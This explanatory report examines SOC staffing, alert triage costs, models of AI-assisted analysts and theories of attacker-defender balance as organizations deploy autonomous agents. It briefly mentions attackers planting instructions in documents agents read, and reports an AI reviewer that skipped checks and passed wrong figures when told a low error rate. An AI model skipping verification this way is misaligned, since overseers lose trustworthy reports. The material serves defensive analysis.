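# Can Defender Labor Keep Pace as Organizations Deploy Many Autonomous Agents?

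## What security operations teams do and what keeping pace means

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems, investigates warnings of possible attacks and starts the response to real ones. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most often has only 2 to 10 people, although 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. SANS is a cybersecurity training institute, and Elastic, which sells security software, sponsored the survey.

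These teams now have to watch the AI agents that organizations are deploying on the networks SOCs protect. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and accounts with little supervision. Attackers are automating too, and so are SOCs, which use AI defenders. These are AI agents that do security work, such as sorting warnings, investigating them or cutting off an infected machine. Judging whether people and AI defenders can handle the load requires some idea of what the work involves.

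### From warning to containment

The work starts with an alert, an automatic warning from a security tool that something may be wrong. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, where it records behavior, raises alerts and can block actions. Other tools watch the traffic between machines. A central log system, called SIEM (security information and event management), gathers records from all these tools and applies its own rules to them. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said endpoint alerts trigger a response, 78% named SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. Horizon3.ai, another security vendor, sponsored the 2026 edition.

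*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next, following guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Triage is the first check of an alert, to decide whether to close, investigate or escalate it. Analysts then establish what happened, how far it spread and what caused it, and document their findings. If the incident is real, the team contains it by stopping the intruder from going further, removes the intruder's tools and restores the affected systems. Evidence found during the clean-up can send the case back to analysis.

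SOCs usually divide this work among three analyst levels. The experience bands below come from Casoria and colleagues, and the division of tasks also draws on *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Typical experience | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0–2 years | Triage, following written playbooks; closes alerts or escalates them |
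| L2 | 3–5 years | Investigation; connects evidence from several systems and judges scope and cause |
| L3 | 6 years or more | Deep technical analysis, forensics, and hunting for intruders who raised no alert |

No formal standard prescribes these levels, and in a very small team one person may do the work of all three. Whoever handles an alert also documents it. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described analysts spending significant time on report templates and alert summaries. Containment often needs people outside the SOC, such as the administrators of the affected server, and the most critical incidents go to a dedicated response team.

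A real case is messier than the diagram. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) reconstructs a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing center at the University of Illinois with a nine-person SOC. At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password, without triggering an alert. At 03:44 the attacker downloaded three files, and the server began scanning 250 outside machines, which raised the first alert. By 07:11 the monitoring tools had raised 1,101 alerts, nearly all about that server, and an analyst then recognized the attack and blocked all access to and from the machine. About an hour later the team confirmed that one of the files was malicious. That evening it closed off outside access to the database service on certain servers, and on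 December 23 it copied the compromised machine for forensics.

In a SOC with levels, the 03:44 alert would go to the L1 analyst on the night shift, who would ask whether a database server has any reason to scan outside machines. An L2 would connect the scan to the log-in and the download, and an L3 would handle the forensic copy. Here containment came before most of the investigation, which was sensible because the server was attacking others. The response was slow to start, with three hours and 27 minutes between the first alert and the first human action. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks at this SOC began outside working hours, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Full investigation took much longer, 53 days on average across the 28 attacks with usable dates.

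### Why most alerts are harmless

Triage can produce false positives, which are harmless events flagged as attacks, and false negatives, which are attacks judged harmless. False positives waste time, and a false negative can go uncorrected because a closed alert may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes. Attacks can also succeed after an alert is escalated. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which a new detection tool spotted the attackers' malware and a SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

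People ignore alarms partly because almost all alarms are false, and better detectors only go so far toward fixing that. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the reason with Bayes' theorem, the rule for working backwards from evidence to cause:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

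Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, it could flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. Catching more intrusions has much less effect on the share of alarms that are real. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, that share is 58% if the detector misses 30% of intrusions and 66% if it misses none.

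The NCSA data are similar. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. They linked 0.01% to successful attacks and 27% to failed attempts, and could not explain 24%. The largest group, 49%, were benign triggers, which are alerts that fire correctly on activity the organization has a reason to allow, such as an outdated Java version that an old system still needs. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks in that period, 1,101 came from the database break-in, so nearly all of them seem to come from one night. Four of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 could not be detected from network alerts. NCSA runs a partly open research network, which attracts a lot of scanning, and the data leave out EDR alerts, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere.

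The 21 practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate detector does not remove these alerts, because the rule correctly matched the activity. Either a person or an AI defender has to know that the particular server is allowed to do what it did, or the rule has to be narrowed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which deals with the alerts a rule produces, from narrowing, which changes the rule permanently. Narrowing saves labor every day afterwards but risks silencing a later attack that fits the exception.

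### The arithmetic of reading everything

The best-known staffing calculation for security operations comes from SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), written by Mathias Fuchs and sponsored by TandemTrace, whose AI platform the paper uses as its illustration. The calculation assumes a mid-sized organization that receives 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each. That takes 750 hours a day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Covering those shifts seven days a week would require about 131 analysts working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

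By comparison, a security operations team usually has 2 to 10 people. Crowley's 2025 report suggests planning around 10, and those ten also cover incident response, threat intelligence and engineering. If all ten spent the same day only on alerts, they would have 80 hours, enough for 480 alerts at ten minutes each or about one minute on each of the 4,500. They also could not all do this every day. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each.

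These inputs are uncertain, but adjusting them to match other figures does not bring the total near ten people. The same paper's abstract cites "upwards of 3,000" alerts for enterprises, which would take about 63 shifts by Fuchs's method. Surveys by or for vendors give similar counts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports 4,330 a day from a study sponsored by Crogl, and Techzine reports 2,992 from a Vectra AI survey. Analysts in the user study for *SherAgent* (2026), an AI investigation system, needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert, so ten minutes is probably more than a routine alert needs and less than a serious one needs.

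The weak point in the estimate of 94 analysts is its assumption that every alert gets its own ten minutes. At NCSA, software blocked 45% of alerts automatically, and about 13,764 a day still remained. At ten minutes each, a team of nine would have to work about 287 shifts a day. The team evidently does not work that way, and neither does any other SOC of ordinary size. SOCs group related alerts, skip the ones they recognize and leave many untouched. The estimate is best read as the number of analysts needed to review every alert. That is a good argument for some kind of filtering, but a weaker one for any particular product.

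### How an organization's own agents change the work

Agents that a company deploys for its own purposes can affect its SOC by creating more activity to monitor, adding accounts and permissions, giving attackers more ways in, and increasing defensive capacity.

Agents open files, query databases and run commands, possibly at all hours, and this activity creates more records. In Axelsson's example, if harmless events double while intrusions stay at two a day, false alarms rise from about 100 to about 200, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 2% to 1%. Axelsson expected something like this from faster computers, which would produce more data to audit without a matching rise in intrusions. The effect of agents could be better or worse than simple doubling suggests, depending on how often their normal behavior triggers rules written for human users.

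Agents also need accounts, which are already a weak spot. Maxim Deweerdt, a SANS instructor who comments in Crowley's 2026 report, writes that most teams have engineered their endpoint monitoring but only assumed that their identity monitoring is adequate. A SOC that doesn't know what normal use of an employee's account looks like will struggle more with an agent's.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials, or plants instructions in a document the agent reads, may gain whatever access the agent has. In the 20 years of NCSA incident reports, attackers most commonly broke in through existing valid accounts, often with stolen credentials. Every agent with a log-in adds another account that attackers could use this way.

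AI defenders add capacity that helps offset these demands. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes triage agents that filter L1 alerts, add context and rank them. In Crowley's 2026 SOC survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. How much capacity an AI defender adds depends heavily on its design. On a test set of 1,247 alerts, Tsegai and colleagues found that five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related ones. Their own design, in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed decision, missed 3.1% and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. AI defenders also add work through the other channels, since an agent that can read every log and isolate any machine holds a very powerful account.

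### Three tests of keeping pace

A SOC keeps pace with its work if it passes three tests:

- Capacity: the alerts that deserve a look get one.
- Speed: the look comes before the intruder finishes.
- Cost: the organization can afford it.

Capacity is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows in advance which alerts need investigation. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The rate is easy to calculate but easy to misread, because a SOC that ignores half its alerts may be skipping benign triggers it has seen many times, or it may be missing malware, as Target did. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of investigations. An AI defender that reaches a decision on every alert but dismisses 40% of the attacks has an uninvestigated rate of zero and still fails the test.

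Whether a SOC is fast enough depends as much on the intruder's speed as on its own. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, and breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. Casoria and colleagues list separate measures for the wait before triage starts, analyzing the alert, and handing an identified incident to responders. AI help with analysis does little for a SOC whose alerts spend most of their time waiting for someone to pick them up, as the database alerts at NCSA apparently did.

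Cost includes salaries, software, and the hours analysts spend checking an AI defender's output and redoing what it got wrong. Organizations cannot freely shift money between people and tools. The 69 security executives in Crowley's 2026 survey named human capital, meaning headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff, as the main limit on funding their priorities. Crowley adds that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new staff. An organization may therefore have the money for an AI defender in a year when it cannot hire the analyst who would check its work.

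The offense-defense balance is what attackers must spend to succeed relative to what defenders must spend to stop them. If AI lowers attackers' costs faster than defenders', the balance can shift against a SOC that passes all three tests today. Theorists disagree about which side cheaper labor favors.

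## A cost model of handing analyst work to AI

An AI assistant saves an analyst time when its answer is right and takes up extra time when its answer is wrong. Whether a SOC benefits overall depends on how often each happens, how much work the analyst still does in each case, and what the AI costs to run. In October 2026, Casoria and colleagues combined these quantities in a model of a SOC's daily costs. The model covers triage, analysis and documentation. It excludes critical alerts, and it excludes containment and recovery because their costs vary too much between incidents.

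### The baseline

The example SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, a volume the researchers chose to represent large enterprises. Automated tools handle most of these, and 208 reach an analyst.

| Severity | Alerts a day | Alerts reaching analysts | Minutes of work each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 850 | 128 | 10 | 21 |
| Medium | 130 | 65 | 30 | 33 |
| High | 20 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 208 | | 69 |

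Sixty-nine hours of work a day, seven days a week, takes about 12 full-time people, more than the 2 to 10 in a typical SOC. Casoria and colleagues start from US wage data and add 43% for taxes and benefits to get hourly costs of about $59 for an L1 analyst, $78 for an L2 and $101 for an L3. With their division of work among the levels, the total is about $4,800 a day, or $1.8 million a year. The wages are official statistics, but the minutes per alert and the mix of severities come from the researchers' own experience, which senior SOC practitioners reviewed, so the total is an illustration rather than a measurement.

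### Analyst time with AI

Three quantities determine how much analyst time the AI saves:

- Accuracy, E, is the probability that the AI's answer is correct.
- The speed ratio, η (eta), is the share of the usual time an analyst still needs when the answer is correct, including the time spent on prompting and checking.
- The rework penalty, β (beta), is the extra time a wrong answer costs on top of doing the whole task by hand, as a share of the usual time.

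Dividing the hours needed with AI by the hours needed without it gives the time ratio:

time ratio = E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

In their reference case, Casoria and colleagues set β equal to η, which means the analyst spends the full assisted time on a wrong answer, notices the error only at the end, and starts again. The formula then simplifies to η + 1 − E. With E = 0.92 and η = 0.75, the time ratio is 0.83.

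For example, if an alert takes ten minutes without AI, a correct AI answer cuts the work to 7.5 minutes and a wrong one raises it to 17.5. Over 100 such alerts, 92 correct answers take 690 minutes and 8 wrong ones take 140, for a total of 830 minutes instead of 1,000. The same proportional reduction in the example SOC cuts the 69 hours to 57. The value of 0.75 comes from trials and field data on security analysts, much of it from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant for this work.

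In the reference case, the share of time saved is E − η, so an AI saves time only if its accuracy exceeds its speed ratio. With η at 0.75, an AI that is 75% accurate saves no time, and one that is 70% accurate adds 5% to the team's hours. Errors that an analyst spots at a glance waste much less time. If β is zero, any accuracy above zero saves some time, and the time ratio at 92% accuracy falls to 0.77.

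Outside security, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, uses the same formula to model an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, the AI takes about 4.5 minutes to write one, and graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. These figures give η = 0.28 and E = 0.39, for a time ratio of 0.89. The AI saved some time even though its drafts usually fell short, because reviewing a draft took about a quarter as long as doing the task.

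### How many more alerts the same hours can cover

If each alert takes 0.83 of the hours it used to, the same hours cover 1 ÷ 0.83, or 1.20, times as many alerts. Alert volume can therefore grow by about 20% without requiring more analyst hours. This calculation extends Casoria and colleagues' model and assumes that the new alerts have the same mix of severities as the old ones and that the same share of them reaches analysts.

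Handling twice as many alerts in the same hours requires a time ratio of 0.5. At 92% accuracy, η would have to fall to 0.42, so a ten-minute alert would have to take 4.2 minutes, including checking. Better accuracy alone cannot achieve this, because an AI that is never wrong but still leaves analysts 75% of the work lets them handle only 33% more alerts. Cutting the analyst's share of the work could increase capacity much more. At 92% accuracy, an AI whose correct answers needed no attention would let the same hours cover about 12 times as many alerts.

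A SOC can handle fewer alerts with a fixed budget than with fixed analyst hours, because the budget must also cover the AI. In the reference case, after paying for the AI's usage and for set-up costs equal to 10% of its current spending, the SOC can handle about 5% more alerts than it does now.

### Which setups pay

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. Casoria and colleagues assume that each alert takes 5 to 15 requests to the AI, depending on severity. At that rate, their high-accuracy cloud model costs about $110 a day, or 54 cents per alert, compared with about $23 of analyst time. A SOC that runs the AI itself instead pays $8 an hour for each specialized chip.

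The researchers compare six types of model, three in the cloud and three self-hosted. Their inputs give these daily results in the reference case, before set-up costs:

| Type of model | Accuracy | Time ratio | Analyst cost saved | Cost of running the AI | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, high accuracy | 92% | 0.83 | $820 | $110 | $710 |
| Cloud, medium | 87% | 0.88 | $580 | $5 | $570 |
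| Cloud, low | 58% | 1.17 | −$820 | $110 | −$930 |
| Self-hosted, high | 88% | 0.87 | $630 | $960 | −$330 |
| Self-hosted, medium | 75% | 1.00 | $0 | $190 | −$190 |
| Self-hosted, low | 45% | 1.30 | −$1,450 | $190 | −$1,640 |

Three of the six models save hours, and only two save money. Set-up costs, such as training staff and changing procedures, are extra. Casoria and colleagues spread them over three years and express them as a share of current costs. At 10%, they come to about $480 a day, or roughly $530,000 over the three years, which cancels most of the saving from even the best model.

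These figures are all averages, and a SOC deciding whether to buy doesn't know its own averages precisely, so the researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each setup, varying the uncertain inputs by between 5% and 35%. In the reference case, only the accurate cloud models had at least an 80% chance of making money, and only when set-up costs stayed below about 10% and uncertainty was at its lowest. Once uncertainty reached 25%, no model had an 80% chance. Alert volume made almost no difference to cloud models because their costs and savings grow together, so having more alerts does not by itself improve the case for buying AI.

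If analysts no longer have to look at correct answers (η = 0), set-up costs could reach 80% to 90% of current spending and the best models would still very likely be profitable. Making wrong answers obvious raises the limit on set-up costs only from about 10% to 20%. According to Casoria and colleagues, automation is the main way to turn a loss into a profit, provided the AI is accurate enough for people to trust it without checking.

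Unchecked answers also let real attacks through. Casoria and colleagues assume that a breach costs $10.22 million, the US average in a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security products. With full automation and set-up costs of 10%, the best model saves about $3,800 a day, so one such breach would wipe out about seven years of savings. In that time the AI would handle roughly 550,000 alerts and, at 92% accuracy, get about 44,000 wrong. Adoption therefore saves money only if fewer than one in 44,000 errors leads to an average breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives a global average of $4.99 million, which would equal about three and a half years of savings, but the US figure better matches a model that uses US wages.

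The limit should count only breaches that analysts working without AI would have prevented. By that measure, AI that only assists analysts has even less room for error, because it saves so little. After set-up costs, the reference case saves about $230 a day, so a single extra breach would cancel more than 120 years of savings.

### Three doubtful assumptions

The accuracy figures come from six sets of security test questions, most of them multiple choice. Casoria and colleagues averaged the available scores for each of 71 models, many of them now obsolete, and call the results imperfect proxies. The sets rarely cover the same models, which produces odd rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75%, while o3, a much later OpenAI model, scores 41%, apparently because its only result comes from a harder test. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

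Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. GPT-4.1 scores 93% on the researchers' list. In the triage test by Tsegai and colleagues, the best of the five standard designs using the same model also judged about 93% of alerts correctly, but it missed two in five of the attack-related ones. This was possible because 82% of the alerts were harmless, so an AI that dismissed every alert would have scored 82%. Casoria and colleagues use a single E for both false positives and false negatives, although only a false negative can lead to a breach.

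Some mistakes were also errors in finding evidence, a skill that multiple-choice questions do not test. One standard design dismissed 98.6% of attack-related alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. It treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it may have searched in the wrong place.

Casoria and colleagues also assume that automated tools remove harmless alerts before analysts see them, without using any labor. That is unrealistic for benign triggers. If analysts spent only the model's triage time, 2 to 12 minutes depending on severity, on each of the other 792 alerts, the daily workload would rise by about 32 hours, or 46%.

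This assumption understates the SOC's workload and leaves out what may be the best use of AI. The model treats AI as a tool that speeds up work on each alert, but an AI defender can also clear harmless alerts without anyone opening them. Tsegai and colleagues' improved design left only 18.4% of alerts to people and cost about 11 cents per alert. If every alert took the same time, the time ratio would be about 0.18, and the same hours would cover about five times as many alerts. The real gain would be smaller because the alerts left to people are probably the harder ones, and the system would also close a few real attacks by mistake.

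The model's weakest assumption is that analysts catch every wrong answer. The speed ratio includes checking time, so the model shows a productivity gain when an analyst stops checking. Lijo illustrates this with the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo treats checking as a search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

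threshold = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing one that was caught)

with both costs in minutes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it costs 10 hours, the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker who knows the AI's true error rate and checks optimally lets through errors at that same 0.85%, however good the AI is, until the AI becomes good enough not to check. Up to that point a better AI makes the work faster but no more reliable. Someone who believes the AI is ten times more accurate than it is will look faster, saving about 12 minutes a task on the clock, but lose about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors come due.

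The loss from a missed attack can be far greater than ten hours. At 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and showing with 95% confidence that an AI meets it would take about 3,600 audited answers with no errors. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 0.7% of the alerts that the improved design closed were attack-related. That is about eight times the threshold, although the rate would be lower on a live network with fewer attacks.

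Lijo also tested an AI reviewer for over-trust by having it check short financial briefs against company filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Telling it to treat the claimed track record as unverified did not fix this. The test was small, covered one AI model, and is weak evidence of how people behave. It is still a warning for SOCs that plan to have one AI defender check another based on a published accuracy score.

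### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

As AI gets cheaper and takes over more of the work, what remains for people is mostly checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which Casoria and colleagues cite as a reason for including checking time. The theory compares two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

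cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

and this falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time. When automating a task costs less than a worker's wage but verifying it costs more than the firm is willing to spend, the firm has a reason to deploy the AI without verification. The firm keeps the savings, while others bear part of the harm when something goes wrong.

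The delay in this formula is longest for the most damaging errors. If an AI defender escalates a harmless alert, an analyst finds out within minutes, but if it closes the alert for a real attack, nobody finds out until someone discovers the intruder, so the delay is the rest of the dwell time. A SOC that judges its AI defender by the alerts it escalates will therefore see only the less damaging errors.

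Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of checkers to make itself worse. Routine work gives people the experience they need to verify work, and automation removes that routine work first. In a SOC that would be L1 triage, where future L2 and L3 analysts learn what normal activity looks like. The paper is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that checking will remain limited by human time. Better tools could make checking much quicker, which would lower κ in Lijo's model, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools.

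Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI, the obvious way around the bottleneck, creates false confidence if the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks. The evidence from Tsegai and colleagues is mixed. When a standard design reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. In the improved design, a separate judge that sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning correctly overturned 31 decisions. All 31 were harmless alerts that the first agent had decided to escalate, so the judge saved analysts work but did not catch any missed attacks. A shared blind spot did appear in a second test scenario, where the system missed one attack because its search returned only the original alert and every agent agreed based on that incomplete evidence.

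### What happens to alerts nobody reviews

If people cannot check everything, a SOC has to decide what happens to the rest. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) model this choice in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. In their simulation, 2% of events are attacks, and three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share p of the alerts, chosen at random. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events. Software acts automatically on every alert they don't reach, for example by blocking a connection. This gives

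attacks acted on = 0.984 × [0.90 × p + (1 − p)]

harmless events acted on = 0.143 × [0.05 × p + (1 − p)]

Most SOCs today do not act automatically on every alert they have no time to read, so the last column below extends the model to a SOC that ignores unreviewed alerts.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Attacks acted on if the SOC ignores the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
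| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 88.5% |

Under automatic action, fewer attacks are stopped as human review increases, because analysts wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten. Per 1,000 events, moving from 12% review to full review would let through about two more attacks but avoid blocking about 117 harmless events. Leaving aside analysts' pay, full review is better unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as a wrongful block. In the last column, by contrast, reviewing more alerts stops more attacks.

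Aljumaily and colleagues' equations do not establish their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Both outcomes change linearly with the amount of review, so if each hour of review costs the same, the cheapest choice is always to review everything or nothing. An optimum in between requires a further assumption, such as that analysts take the most suspicious alerts first or make more mistakes when overworked. The simulation uses invented detectors, and the researchers acknowledge that automatic responses can fail and that an attacker could exploit them.

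The default for unreviewed alerts matters most when alerts grow faster than staff. Suppose volume doubles and a team that reviewed 25% of its alerts can review only about 12%. If software acts on the rest, the share of harmless events it disrupts rises from 10.9% to 12.6%, and detection barely changes. If the SOC ignores the rest, the share of attacks it stops falls by half.

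## Theories of whether attackers or defenders gain from cheaper labor

The cost models so far hold attacks fixed while AI changes defense. Attackers can buy the same cheap labor, so a SOC that handles twice as many alerts per analyst may still fall behind. Most of the theory about what happens when both sides become more productive predates today's AI models and treats better tools as equivalent to more effort.

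### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the balance between attackers and defenders may change as both spend more. People often describe the balance as a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. This implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which may be false. For example, a wall along half a border stops few invaders because they go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection.

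Their model of cyberattacks covers zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them do not. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The expected number left for the attacker is

flaws only the attacker knows = A × (N − D) ÷ N

In a system with 100 flaws where each side finds the same share s, this becomes 100 × s × (1 − s).

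| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, flaws the defender also finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws. If each finds 10 of 100, the defender's discoveries take away only about one of the attacker's ten, so extra effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer, because the defender also finds most of the attacker's discoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They treat improvements in automated search as increases in both sides' effort, so the same AI tool could hurt a defender who starts out finding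 10% of flaws and help one who starts at 60%.

Recent scans suggest that defenders had missed many flaws in real software, though the total number is unknown. The AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them basic components of the internet. The model flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious findings and confirmed 1,587. Anthropic sells the model, but the outside checks make the result more credible. Human review remains the slow step, with about 72% of the serious findings still awaiting careful assessment.

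The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, but attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and 40 of them coincide, the attacker has 10 flaws that the defender missed, compared with an expected 25 if the discoveries were independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favors the defender. They concluded in 2019 that the short-term effect of automated search was ambiguous, and that defenders would clearly win in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

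### How growing networks strain the model

That last condition is difficult for an organization deploying agents to meet, because the formula describes a fixed system over a single period, with no new flaws. Suppose agents write so much new code that the number of flaws doubles to 200, while each side still finds as many as before. If each side finds 90, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds rises from 9 to about 50. If each side finds 10, that number rises only from 9 to 9.5. In this model, growth does the most harm to defenders who had been finding nearly all the flaws.

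The assumption that defenders fix what they find matters just as much. If a defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, more searching by both sides never helps it. The attacker has about 10 usable flaws when each side finds 10% of all flaws, and 50 when each side finds all of them. Strictly speaking, those 50 are no longer zero-days, since the defender knows about them, but an attacker can still use them.

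Accounts and connections fit the model even less well. An agent with access to the payroll database is working as its owners intended, so there is no flaw to find and remove. The risk is that somebody hijacks the agent, and the organization cannot eliminate that risk without taking away the access the agent needs to do its job.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's general argument is that offensive-then-defensive scaling appears when a defender wins wherever it has full coverage and can eventually cover everything. They did not apply it to SOC work, but another case they analyze, missile defense, resembles triage more closely than flaw-hunting does. Every incoming missile needs its own interceptor, and each interceptor sometimes misses. Translated to intrusions:

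missed intrusions = attempts × (chance that one check misses) ^ (checks per attempt)

If a SOC checks each of 1,000 attempted attacks once and catches 90%, it misses 100. If attackers and defenders both double their effort, it misses 200. Attackers don't run out of attacks to try, so equal growth favors them at every scale, and defenders have to increase their effort faster. A second independent check on each of the 2,000 attempts would cut the misses to 20, and AI defenders at a few cents per alert could make that affordable. But the agents in the test by Tsegai and colleagues sometimes shared a blind spot, so their checks were not always independent.

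### Firms that were not worth attacking

All of this assumes that defenders respond to the threat. Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that most companies do not. They call a firm with old software, few security staff and slow patching a trailing-edge organization. Many such firms have escaped serious attacks because attackers were too busy to target them.

Murphy and Stone's argument starts from attackers' costs. An attacker goes after a firm only if the expected return exceeds the cost, and until recently most of that cost was skilled human time. People had to choose the target, adapt the exploit and find their way through an unfamiliar network. Few people had the skills, many of them could earn a good living in software instead, and some feared prison. In a made-up example, an attack that costs $10,000 in labor and has a 5% chance of yielding $100,000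 loses money on average. If the labor costs $1,000, attacking that firm and every similar one makes money. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the labor an attack takes, let less skilled people attack, and hide the habits and working hours that investigators use to identify culprits.

In the 100-flaw example, if the defender still finds 10% of flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10% to 90%, the number of flaws known only to the attacker rises from 9 to 81. The firm never reaches the part of the curve where more effort helps it, because its own effort has not increased.

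Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey of businesses to show how little many firms do about security. Only 32% had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year. The survey is public and has no security vendor behind it, but it measures policies more than practice, and a company with a two-week rule may not follow it.

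Equifax, the US credit reporting agency, is their example of how a large firm ends up in this group. On March 6, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a component that Equifax used in its web applications, announced a critical flaw. Equifax began patching at once and finished within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in on May 13, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight problems with Equifax's patching and recommended automated tools and a proper inventory of systems, which Equifax had not put in place. The company had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, so the failure was not simply a shortage of staff.

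The weakest claim in the argument is that labor has been the main limit on attackers. Murphy and Stone infer this from the large number of vulnerable firms and the small number of damaging attacks, but other explanations also fit. WannaCry, malicious software that spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, needed almost no labor per victim. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned its makers only about $250,000 in ransom. WannaCry may not be typical of crime in general, since a researcher stopped it early and its purpose is still unclear, but it does suggest that turning access into money can be a separate limit. AI helps with that only if it makes victims more likely to pay or stolen data easier to sell.

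A writer in Lawfare, a US outlet on law and security policy, reaches a compatible conclusion by considering large organizations. Their large networks generate plenty of data, which improves their defensive AI, so the writer expects automation to change least in contests between states and well-funded targets. If both arguments are right, an average across all organizations would hide most of the variation in how automation affects them.

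### Why a sensible firm leaves some risk alone

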